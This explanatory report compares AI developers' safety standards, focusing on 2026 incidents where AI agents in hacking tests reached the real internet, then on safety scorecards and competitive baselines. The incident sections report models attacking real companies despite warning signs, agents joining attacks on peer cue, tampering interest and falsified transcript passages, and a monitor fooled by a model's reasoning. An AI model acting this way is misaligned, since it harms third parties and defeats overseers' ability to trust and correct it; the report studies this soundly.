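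The fault at Irregular was basic. Since 1999 internet engineers have reserved address endings such as .test and .example so that invented addresses can't lead anywhere real. Irregular could have used one of these or checked who owned the name, and any of its four clients could have checked that the test was offline. Meta attributed its incident to Irregular's misconfiguration. That may be the whole cause, but Meta still has to answer for the incident, just as a bank has to answer to its customers when a contractor leaks their data.

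Anthropic handled notification well. It identified three incidents on a Friday and contacted the affected organisations on the Monday. The two it could reach had noticed nothing and might never have found out otherwise. Anthropic had already stopped its hacking tests on the Thursday, and it added the missing checks before resuming them. An ordinary assessor would say that it supervised a supplier carelessly but then corrected the problem well.

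OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later, which is also good. Its record before that is much worse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in early August that OpenAI's staff did not notice their models' behaviour for weeks. The company's fuller account later that month showed that some staff had noticed, which is worse in one respect. One team saw the message board in late May and the staff on call saw it in June, but the leaders who dealt with the trouble in July did not know about it. A well-run software company should be able to pass a warning between teams within six weeks.

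Google said it made sure the three companies knew and had worked with Irregular to change the testing procedures. Xinhua's report of the statement doesn't give the date of the notice, which matters because the break-ins happened in May. Meta said in August that it was still investigating and would publish a report. Both companies let a supplier run a dangerous test unchecked, but an assessor needs more dates before judging how they responded.

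### As nuclear plants or airlines

High-reliability industries treat a loss of containment as an accident in itself, however little damage follows. A radiation leak from a reactor is an accident even if the wind blows it out to sea. By this standard, Google's assurance that the companies came to no harm would count for little.

OpenAI should have stopped on 27 June. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor could have halted the test, but the OpenAI staff responsible for responding to alarms let it continue. When OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, it closed the security holes it knew about and resumed testing two days later. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a hole it didn't know about. The company has since admitted it didn't understand at the time what the message board meant for containment. A nuclear operator in that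 position would be expected to keep the plant shut.

After 20 July OpenAI went much further. It shut down the family of research models behind the attack and reported the job finished by 23 July, but found another version still in use on 29 July. Switching off every copy, the closest equivalent here to an evacuation plan, took nine days. In late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. Under a new rule, people responding to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, someone had to make the case for stopping.

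Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, but its failure came earlier. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment, and that outside tests were the main gap in its monitoring. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found break-ins in six, or roughly one in 23,500. If airline flights crashed at that rate, there would be about four crashes a day worldwide. None of the break-ins killed anyone, so the comparison is only about frequency, but it shows roughly how far the tests were from the reliability of routine flight.

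Anthropic now wants outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the test is sealed, watch the evaluation in real time, and make sure the task can be solved. The last step addresses a problem OpenAI also had. OpenAI's models had never solved 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack.

When an American airliner crashes, a government board investigates and the airline cannot edit the findings. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, work on its premises for six days. They took no payment and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they concentrated on a single week in July. The earlier warnings in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside their remit, and OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. Wijk and colleagues reported that, apart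 from the gaps they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they praised the exercise as a precedent. It is a good precedent for a voluntary inquiry, but an air-crash investigator would not accept those terms. Anthropic's agreement with METR looks stronger as written, because it runs for eight weeks, which both sides can extend, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows staff to share confidential information.

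METR wants such inquiries to become routine for the worst cases, and it wants outsiders to be able to run the models and study the training data. By then it had documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Sharing warnings also proved valuable that summer, when one disclosure set off a search across much of the industry. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records two days later. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about the incident involving OpenAI's models. Meta's announcement followed within a week. Google's incidents dated from May, and if Google knew about them then, a prompt warning could have started the same search weeks earlier. The aviation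 industry's near-miss reports exist to spread that kind of warning.

OpenAI fails the high-reliability standard most clearly, because it restarted a dangerous test without understanding why the last one had gone wrong. Anthropic fails on containment but comes fairly close to meeting the standard on halting and sharing lessons. Meta and Google fail on containment, and Google also does badly on sharing lessons.

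### As organisations that mean to align very capable AI

Under the alignment-competence standard, the open connection at Irregular matters less than what the models did after getting through it. In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that Claude had been told it was offline and had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis. It concluded that it had put too much weight on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that Claude had shown biased reasoning and recklessness.

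The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early on, the model wrote that publishing the software would be wrong if the internet was real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Anthropic's researchers re-ran the model from points partway through the incident and changed what it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same results without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

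Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. The unreleased model worked hard to test whether the internet was real, reached the wrong answer, and later corrected itself and stopped. When the researchers re-ran that model, it kept attacking in most cases, so the stop, which had looked encouraging in July, may have been luck.

OpenAI's agents had a different fault. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. One agent paused over running unauthorised commands on Hugging Face's system, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small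 falsified passages.

The models showed little tendency to alter their written reasoning, which is fortunate because OpenAI relies heavily on reading it. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if they had been running. The July version would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since tuned its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. Anthropic tried a similar monitor on its own incidents, and it missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

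Both companies failed the standard of predicting what training will produce, because neither foresaw how bad this could be. Both knew that models cheat on tests, and Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults before releasing its models. Its pre-release checks found nothing so serious, partly because it had never run a hacking test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. OpenAI later found that complicated cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack.

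How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is. An optimist can point out that the faults appeared before any catastrophe and that developers are reducing them. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in Anthropic's reconstruction of its case, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI found that its agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software its customers' version uses. A pessimist would answer that the newer models always described their surroundings as simulated before doing harm, and they were right in the reconstruction, so nobody knows what they would do on the real internet. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent more such incidents as agents improve. Even an optimist has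 to accept that 30% is a poor result for a fault the developer already knows about.

Google says Gemini stopped once it worked out that the systems were real, and that its behavior was not misalignment. Google may be right, but Anthropic said much the same about its own models in July and changed its mind after re-running them. The verdict on Google should therefore be "not shown" until someone re-runs Gemini, and the same applies to Meta's model.

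### The three verdicts together

| Standard | Decisive fact | Verdict | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology company | All four developers used a supplier's test without making sure it was offline | Anthropic: careless, then a good repair. OpenAI: careless and slow to act on warnings, then prompt. Meta and Google: careless, response unclear | When Meta and Google learned of the break-ins, and when they told the victims |
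| High-reliability industry | OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service | OpenAI: clear failure. Anthropic: fails on containment, close on halting. Meta: fails on containment. Google: fails on containment and on sharing | For every developer, an outside inquiry whose findings the company can't edit |
| Alignment competence | Models carried on despite signs that their targets were real or off limits, and their developers hadn't predicted it | OpenAI and Anthropic: fail. Meta and Google: not shown | Re-runs of Gemini and Meta's model, and predictions written down before training |

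All three standards condemn the same practice. Each of the four developers let a model practise hacking in a test that was connected to the real internet, without making sure that the test was isolated. A software buyer would call that a failure to check a supplier, a nuclear inspector would call it a missing barrier, and someone worried about alignment would say that nobody should trust an untested model to recognise where the exercise ends. A developer therefore can't escape this criticism by arguing that the critic has compared it with the wrong kind of organisation. The problem also takes little effort to fix, since much of the remedy is to check the connection before each test and have someone watching who can stop it.

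### The company that looks hardest finds the most

Anthropic has published four incidents and a severe judgement of its own models. Google confirmed three break-ins only after a newspaper had reported them, and denied any misalignment. A count of admitted alignment failures would favour Google, but the main difference may be that Anthropic investigated more thoroughly. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering records for METR, and its public record would look better if it had stopped after the first search.

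Suppose two companies each have ten break-ins in a year. One searches all its records, finds eight and publishes them. The other searches a tenth of its records, finds one and says nothing. The public sees eight incidents at the careful company and none at the other.

The press can add to the penalty. Three days after OpenAI's first announcement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for the company to say more, and a later Fortune headline put the cost of the publicity in the millions. After Anthropic's first announcement, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* joked that the company was boasting. Google was criticized too, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) made Google's months of silence its headline. But Google avoided the worst weeks of coverage,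 and would have avoided the criticism entirely if nobody had told the newspaper.

An assessor can correct for this by recording the size of the search next to the number of incidents. In its wider search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious as the four known cases. This evidence is useful but limited, because Claude was checking transcripts from Claude models, and Anthropic's own work shows that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. The search did find all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring. If a developer hasn't described a search, the assessor should enter "unknown" for the number of incidents, because entering zero would reward the developer for not looking.

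We should judge a company's conduct separately from any credit we give it for candour, or it could earn forgiveness by confessing often. Companies also choose how to present what they confess. Anthropic's July announcement listed several ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that most were not alignment failures, a claim it had to retract six weeks later.

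## How published scorecards set and scale their grades

The AI Safety Index gives Anthropic a C+, and many people will see that grade in a headline, while few will read a technical report on a test break-in. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. It stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 edition on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect that summer's news about the break-ins. A reader also can't tell from the letter alone what the graders compared Anthropic with.

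### Inside the AI Safety Index

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered company documents, research papers, test results and news reports, and sent the companies a survey of 35 questions. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the companies. Each expert graded only domains close to their field, and gave every company one letter grade per domain. The institute set no weights within a domain, so one expert could treat a missing audit as decisive while another gave more weight to bug bounties.

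The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American college scale, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
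| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

These grades come from the institute's results table. The institute's text differs from the table twice, giving OpenAI a C+ overall and implying that the best grade for existential safety was a C-. The table is more reliable because its overall letter grades all match the scores beside them, the institute repeats the D+ in its detailed results for existential safety, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C for OpenAI.

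The Future of Life Institute seems to round grades down, which makes small differences look large. Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B-, and OpenAI is 0.02 short of a C+. The *AI Safety Index* from December 2025 gave OpenAI a score of 2.31 and a C+, so OpenAI has since dropped a grade by losing 0.03 points. One reviewer changing one domain grade could account for the whole drop. If five reviewers grade a domain and one lowers OpenAI from a B to a C, the domain average falls by 0.2, and the overall score, which averages six domains, falls by 0.033.

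### What an A would take

The institute describes its grading scales as absolute, with the same expectations for every company regardless of size or country, but its account of the method doesn't include the requirements for an A. It gave reviewers summaries of the relevant laws, such as the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53, but told them to use their own judgement and not to treat the laws as a marking scheme. One reviewer may therefore give an A to a company that goes well beyond the law, while another may reserve it for a company that can prove its systems are safe.

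The reviewers' comments suggest that they had different standards in mind. One called Alibaba Cloud's test results "stronger than expected", comparing them with what that reviewer thought such a company would manage. Another judged Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk against the size of the task and found it "sensible but entirely inadequate". Russell's complaint, quoted on the Future of Life Institute's website, that companies plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so" would apply even if every company did the same.

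Comparison between companies also affects an earlier step, the choice of indicators. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 *AI Safety Index* (2025) chose indicators first by whether they would reveal substantive differences between companies. The 2026 edition likewise concentrates on areas where the institute could find meaningful differences. This is sensible in a ranking, because a question that every company answers alike can't separate them, but it can leave out things that all of them do badly or keep secret. For example, the institute doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish enough about it. An assessor could therefore learn little from the 37 indicators about whether a criminal gang could steal a model.

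The six domains also draw on different reference classes. The matching below is rough and is not the institute's own.

| Domain | Examples of what reviewers looked at | Closest standard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Published instructions to models, incident reporting, positions on new laws | Ordinary company | B+ | B- | B- |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents, military use | Ordinary company | B- | C | C |
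| Governance and accountability | Legal structure, treatment of whistleblowers | Ordinary company, with parts of high reliability | B | C | C- |
| Safety frameworks | Risk limits, safeguards, independent oversight | High reliability | B- | C+ | C |
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing | High reliability | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling AI at least as capable as people | Alignment competence | D+ | D+ | D |

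Anthropic's C+ is the average of all these domains. Without existential safety, its average would rise to between 2.8 and 3.0, a B-. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology could reasonably prefer that figure, but someone who thinks alignment is very hard should read only the last row, because averaging hides a failure there, as it would on Yudkowsky's six dimensions. For example, a company with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would average 3.33, a B+.

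Chinese companies are also hard to grade. In July 2025 the institute gave both of the Chinese companies it assessed an F, but noted that it was scoring them partly on voluntary self-governance, which is less common in China, where the state already regulates AI. By 2026 it was giving reviewers a guide to Chinese law, but it still attributed Z.ai's grade largely to Chinese regulation rather than to leadership by the company. Whether a company deserves credit for obeying a strict law depends on the purpose of the grade. A customer cares that the safeguard exists, whatever the reason, while a donor who wants to know how the company would behave without the law has to leave that credit out.

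### SaferAI's percentages

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, is more open about what it grades against. In December 2025 its researchers published a study that scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

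According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which covered an earlier round of the ratings, 0% on a criterion means the framework doesn't mention it and 100% means exemplary practice. In the study, a company that barely acknowledges a criterion gets 10%, and one that covers it well with minor gaps gets 75%. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers scored first, two others checked the scores for consistency, and they published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions.

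Each criterion has only a small effect on the total. In the July 2025 scores reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), governance made up a quarter of the total, and decision-making made up a quarter of governance. Decision-making contained four equally weighted criteria, so each was worth about 1.6 points out of 100. xAI scored 40% on decision-making and OpenAI 28%. Much of xAI's lead came from naming who was responsible for each risk, for which it got 75% and OpenAI 10%. A company can therefore score well on part of a scorecard by filling in one section of a document.

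Anthropic came first in the December study with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. No company scored above 50% in any of the four parts.

SaferAI's researchers call their full standard aspirational and admit that low scores may be natural in so young a field. They chose a demanding standard to find the gaps between AI companies and older industries. But they didn't score any nuclear operator or airline, so nobody knows whether a well-run one would get 95% or 60% on the same criteria. This affects how harshly to judge Anthropic's 34%, which would be more than half the best airline's score if that airline got 60%.

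### The imaginary company that copies everyone

The researchers calculated a peer ceiling to find out how much companies could improve without inventing new practices. It is the score of an imaginary company that adopts, for each criterion, the best practice found at any developer. Suppose two companies are graded on two equally weighted criteria. One scores 80% and 20%, and the other scores 10% and 60%. Their averages are 50% and 35%, while the peer ceiling is 70%, the average of 80% and 60%.

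The peer ceiling for the twelve real companies was 54%, three times the median. It was highest for governance, at 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Banks and companies in other industries already have boards, risk officers and auditors, so AI companies could adopt these practices if they wanted to. The ceiling for analysing risk was only 39%. The researchers suggest that better methods may not exist yet, which fits the difficulty of estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

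The peer ceiling is a useful answer to a company that calls the full standard impossible. But it only compares AI companies with one another, so it doesn't test for practices that none of them has adopted. All twelve scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, so the imaginary company also scores 0% on that, and a real company could match the ceiling while keeping the right to suppress a damaging report.

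A company outside the five leading developers also has the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a company without the most dangerous models may give up little by making strict promises. G42, for example, has the best score for promising outside audits. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so SaferAI's own advice probably raised the ceiling a little. The researchers disclosed this, and readers can recalculate the ceiling without G42 from the published scores.

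### One score, three verdicts

The same scores look very different depending on what a reader divides them by.

| Company | Share of the full standard | Share of the peer ceiling (54%) | Multiple of the median (18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 63% | 1.9 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 61% | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 37% | 1.1 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 33% | 1.0 |
| Cohere | 8% | 15% | 0.4 |

Anthropic ranks first in every column because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order. A critic could accurately write that Anthropic meets only a third of the standard, an investor that it reaches nearly two thirds of the peer ceiling, and Anthropic's press office that it scores almost twice as much as a typical company. With a pass mark of 50%, Anthropic fails against the full standard but passes against the peer ceiling.

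The last two columns can also change when a company's framework doesn't. If other developers improved enough to raise the peer ceiling to 68%, Anthropic's unchanged framework would fall from 63% of the ceiling to 50%. If the weaker companies got worse and the median fell to 12%, the same framework would go from 1.9 times the median to 2.8 times. Comparing only the five leading developers raises the median to 21% and lowers Anthropic's multiple to 1.6.

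The 34% describes a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. SaferAI's ratings website, which SaferAI updated in July 2026, has current figures for individual companies.

Scorers can also use very different standards. An older assessment, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, compared companies' policies with the British government's list of best practices and gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%. SaferAI gave them 34% and 18%. Changes to the policies in the meantime may explain part of the drop, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. When the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded safety frameworks in 2026, they used SaferAI's list of topics and gave Anthropic a B-, which is about two thirds of an A on the college scale. They were grading a newer policy, but the larger difference is probably that SaferAI measured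 the distance to exemplary practice, while the reviewers could decide for themselves what deserved a B.

### Two narrower scorecards

The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman scored companies on the website AI Lab Watch, based on what he thought they should do to avert extreme risks. In July 2025 he gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0% (Stein-Perlman, 2025). For sharing information about risks, he gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 13%. The planning category covers whether a company has prepared for dangerous abilities that arrive soon and for safety turning out to be hard, so it comes close to the alignment-competence standard. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated the site in September 2025, so it is a record of past conduct.

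Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rewards disclosure even when the disclosed practice is bad. In CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, one point is for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining whether and how it respects website owners' opt-outs. The wording apparently allows a company to earn that point by admitting that it ignores them. This is a reasonable way to measure transparency, since the public is better off knowing, but it would be a mistake to read the total as a safety score. Stein-Perlman, by contrast, thinks companies should keep some research on AI capabilities to themselves, so a company could do badly on Stanford's index for secrecy he would approve of.

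The choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. SaferAI put Meta (21%) narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI explains that it looked only at the companies' frameworks. Meta's contained more explicit promises about how it would model threats, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also counted other work, such as safety research, and Google DeepMind does a lot of it. SaferAI concludes that the scorecards complement one another, which is fair as long as people don't cite only the one that supports their view.

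Agreement between scorecards is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some scorecards draw on others. The Future of Life Institute used evidence from SaferAI for its grades on safety frameworks and used AI Lab Watch's list of research papers for its grades on existential safety. If SaferAI missed an important promise in a framework, the institute's reviewers might easily miss it too.

### Promises, silence and changing rules

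A company can make excellent promises in its framework and not keep them. SaferAI's researchers mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety document, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. They also admit that a company could earn a good score for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything. They grade only frameworks because these are formal commitments, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once and then dropped. Counting every publication would also favour large companies that publish a lot. These are good reasons to limit the study to frameworks, but they also mean that the result shouldn't be called a safety score.

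Companies that disclose little are harder to grade. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have published almost nothing on how they treat whistleblowers. Some of the institute's reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies either. The institute concedes that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. It also treats answering its survey as a separate indicator. In 2026, xAI failed to answer for the first time and dropped from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers had many other complaints about xAI, so the missing survey explains at most part of the drop.

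Rewarding disclosure makes sense for safeguards, because outsiders can't rely on ones they know nothing about. But it doesn't work for incidents, because the company that searches hardest for them has the most to report. In 2026 the institute added an indicator for major safety incidents and how companies responded to them. Its reviewers will have to decide whether to mark Anthropic down more for the four break-ins it published than a competitor for reporting nothing.

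Reviewers also disagree, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Three Cs produce the same average as two Bs and an F, even though the F means one reviewer thinks the company has failed completely. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between December 2025 and July 2026, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's weaker pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Without the individual grades, outsiders can't tell whether other reviewers agreed. Confidentiality may help experts be frank about companies that fund research in their field. The institute could keep individual grades confidential and still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain.

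SaferAI's published reasons make disagreements easier to find, but grading still requires judgement. In July 2025 SaferAI gave OpenAI 50% for how clearly its framework defined who decides whether a model goes ahead. The December study gave 75% for the same criterion, although OpenAI hadn't changed its framework since April. The difference adds less than half a point to OpenAI's total, but it is still a reason not to read much into Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI.

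Changes in the rules make comparisons over time unreliable. SaferAI's first ratings were out of 5, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* counted anything above 4 as strong, so they don't convert neatly into today's percentages. Those ratings also covered all of a company's public documents, not just its framework. The Future of Life Institute went from 33 indicators in July 2025 to 37 a year later. SaferAI analyzed the frameworks for the institute in 2025, but the institute's own reviewers now grade them. The institute says it keeps its indicators largely stable, and it kept all 35 from December 2025 when it added two, so recent changes in its grades are easier to trust than older ones. A scorer could make comparisons more reliable by regrading the old evidence under the new rules and publishing both results for one edition.

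### Five questions to ask of any scorecard

1. **What would earn full marks, and has anyone ever earned them?** If the scorer can't describe an A, the grade is probably a comparison with whatever the reviewers are used to seeing.
2. **Would the grade change if only the competitors changed?** If so, it is relative, whatever the scorer calls it, and it can't show that a company is safe enough.
3. **What did the scorer look at, and what happens when a company says nothing?** A score based on promises is most useful to someone who intends to enforce them. A buyer needs test results for the product on sale.
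4. **Can a good mark in one area cancel a failure in another?** If it can, look up the lowest mark, and check whether it falls in the area that matters for the decision.
5. **What changed since the last edition?** Before concluding that a company has improved, check whether the criteria, the reviewers or the list of companies changed too, and whether the difference is larger than one reviewer could cause.

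## Comparing a developer with its competitors

The best reason to compare developers with one another is to check their claims about which safeguards are possible. If a company calls a safeguard impossible but a competitor already uses it, the company is probably wrong. This check is useful because nobody knows in advance how well a company could protect its models against misuse, or what this would cost, and the company has reasons to exaggerate the difficulty.

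### What rivals' results reveal

In a 1985 paper, the economist Andrei Shleifer worked out the logic of what he called yardstick competition, using the case of regulated monopolies such as local utilities. If a regulator pays each company its own costs plus a profit, the company has no reason to save money, and the regulator can't demand efficient costs without knowing what they are. Shleifer proposed paying each company according to the costs of the others.

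Suppose three similar water companies spend £10, £12 and £14 a month to supply a household, and the regulator lets each charge the average cost of the other two. The lowest-cost company may charge £13 and makes £3. The highest-cost company may charge only £11 and loses £3. If it cuts its cost to £10, it can still charge £11, so it keeps the whole saving. The cut also reduces what the other two may charge, which pushes them to save as well. In Shleifer's model, identical companies end up putting the efficient amount of effort into cutting costs, without the regulator having to work out what that amount is.

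Comparing companies with each other works only if they are similar or the regulator can correct for their differences. The companies must not collude, and the regulator must be willing to let a bad performer go bankrupt. The method also improves only what the regulator measures. Shleifer's example was Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, which began paying hospitals a fixed price for each type of case in 1983. Hospitals discharged patients sooner, and RAND researchers later found that, among patients who went home, the share in an unstable condition had risen from 10% to 15%.

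Comparison has raised standards among AI developers in a similar way. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. By early 2026 eleven other companies had one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). Anthropic's announcement of its new policy (2026) says that some competitors now use classifiers like its own, programs that block help with biological weapons. Once one company had run such classifiers at a reasonable cost, the others could hardly call them impractical.

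Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it a race to the top when one developer's responsible practices lead its competitors to improve theirs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this story, but he also admits that a company does the most to raise others' standards when it leads the field, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

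AI safety fits Shleifer's conditions badly. A water company's costs appear in its accounts, but nobody can look up a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe. A yardstick comparison also cancels out whatever the companies have in common. That helps when they share bad luck, such as a drought that raises every water company's costs, but it hides a shared fault. All four developers in the 2026 break-ins had used tests from the same supplier without checking that the tests were offline, and ranking the four would not have revealed the mistake.

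### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two American industries tried to improve through peer pressure after a disaster, with very different results.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends roughly two weeks at a plant, watches people work and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the industry's chief executives hear them at a private meeting, which Joseph Rees described in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The operators' shared insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Stricter federal rules also contributed to the fall, as did operators' discovery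 that reliable plants make more money.

INPO also depended on the regulator. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owners a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Even together, INPO and the regulator could miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only about a centimetre of lining to hold back the pressure.

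The chemical industry started its programme, Responsible Care, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The main American trade association made the programme a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In the early years, they assessed their own compliance, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

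In 2000 the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members, using the toxic-release reports required by federal law. Their data covered about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They found no sign that the programme made its members improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because poor performers can join and benefit from the programme's reputation.

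In later work, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found even worse results for pollution, estimating that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. But they also found that membership cut accidents by about two thirds, possibly because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, peer pressure among AI developers should work better on faults that drive away customers than on risks that fall on everyone.

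The nuclear and chemical industries differ in too many ways for anyone to be sure which difference mattered. But INPO inspected nuclear plants, an insurer charged more for bad grades, and the government agency behind INPO could close a plant. Nobody enforced the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes this way during the years King and Lenox studied. AI developers' voluntary promises look more like Responsible Care.

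### Marginal risk and its baselines

Developers also use these comparisons to decide which safeguards their own models need. They assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. GovAI considers this difference generally easier to measure than the total risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of a successful biological attack is 100 in a million without AI and rises step by step as better models appear, reaching 155 in a million once a company releases its newest model.

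| Baseline | Chance under the baseline (per million) | Risk the new model seems to add |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 100 | 55 |
| The best models of 2023 | 110 | 45 |
| The world after the company's own previous release | 140 | 15 |
| The models that rivals already offer | 150 | 5 |

The public faces the same 155 in every row. A company that chooses the last baseline can call its contribution small, and the next company to release a model can then use 155 as its baseline.

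A baseline with a fixed date doesn't shift when a competitor releases a new model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses one in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a model could substitute for the rare specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit, and the policy suggests judging this by imagining a world whose best AI models date from 2023.

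Other industries also use marginal risk, but rarely with a competitor as the baseline. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax the rules because another airline has killed more people. The closest parallel GovAI found is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, while AI companies mostly are not.

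### What the companies' policies allow

In October 2025, GovAI counted thirteen organisations with safety frameworks, at least six of which referred to competitors' models in this way, openly or by implication. The table compares four of them. Companies revise these documents often, so an assessor should check for a newer version before relying on any row.

| Developer and date of the policy | What the company may take from a competitor's conduct | Conditions |
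|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It may justify going ahead partly by the risk that other companies' models already pose | If total risk is high, it must publish the comparison, the benefits it expects and its efforts to get regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and an outside trust must approve |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | It must confirm the facts rigorously, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
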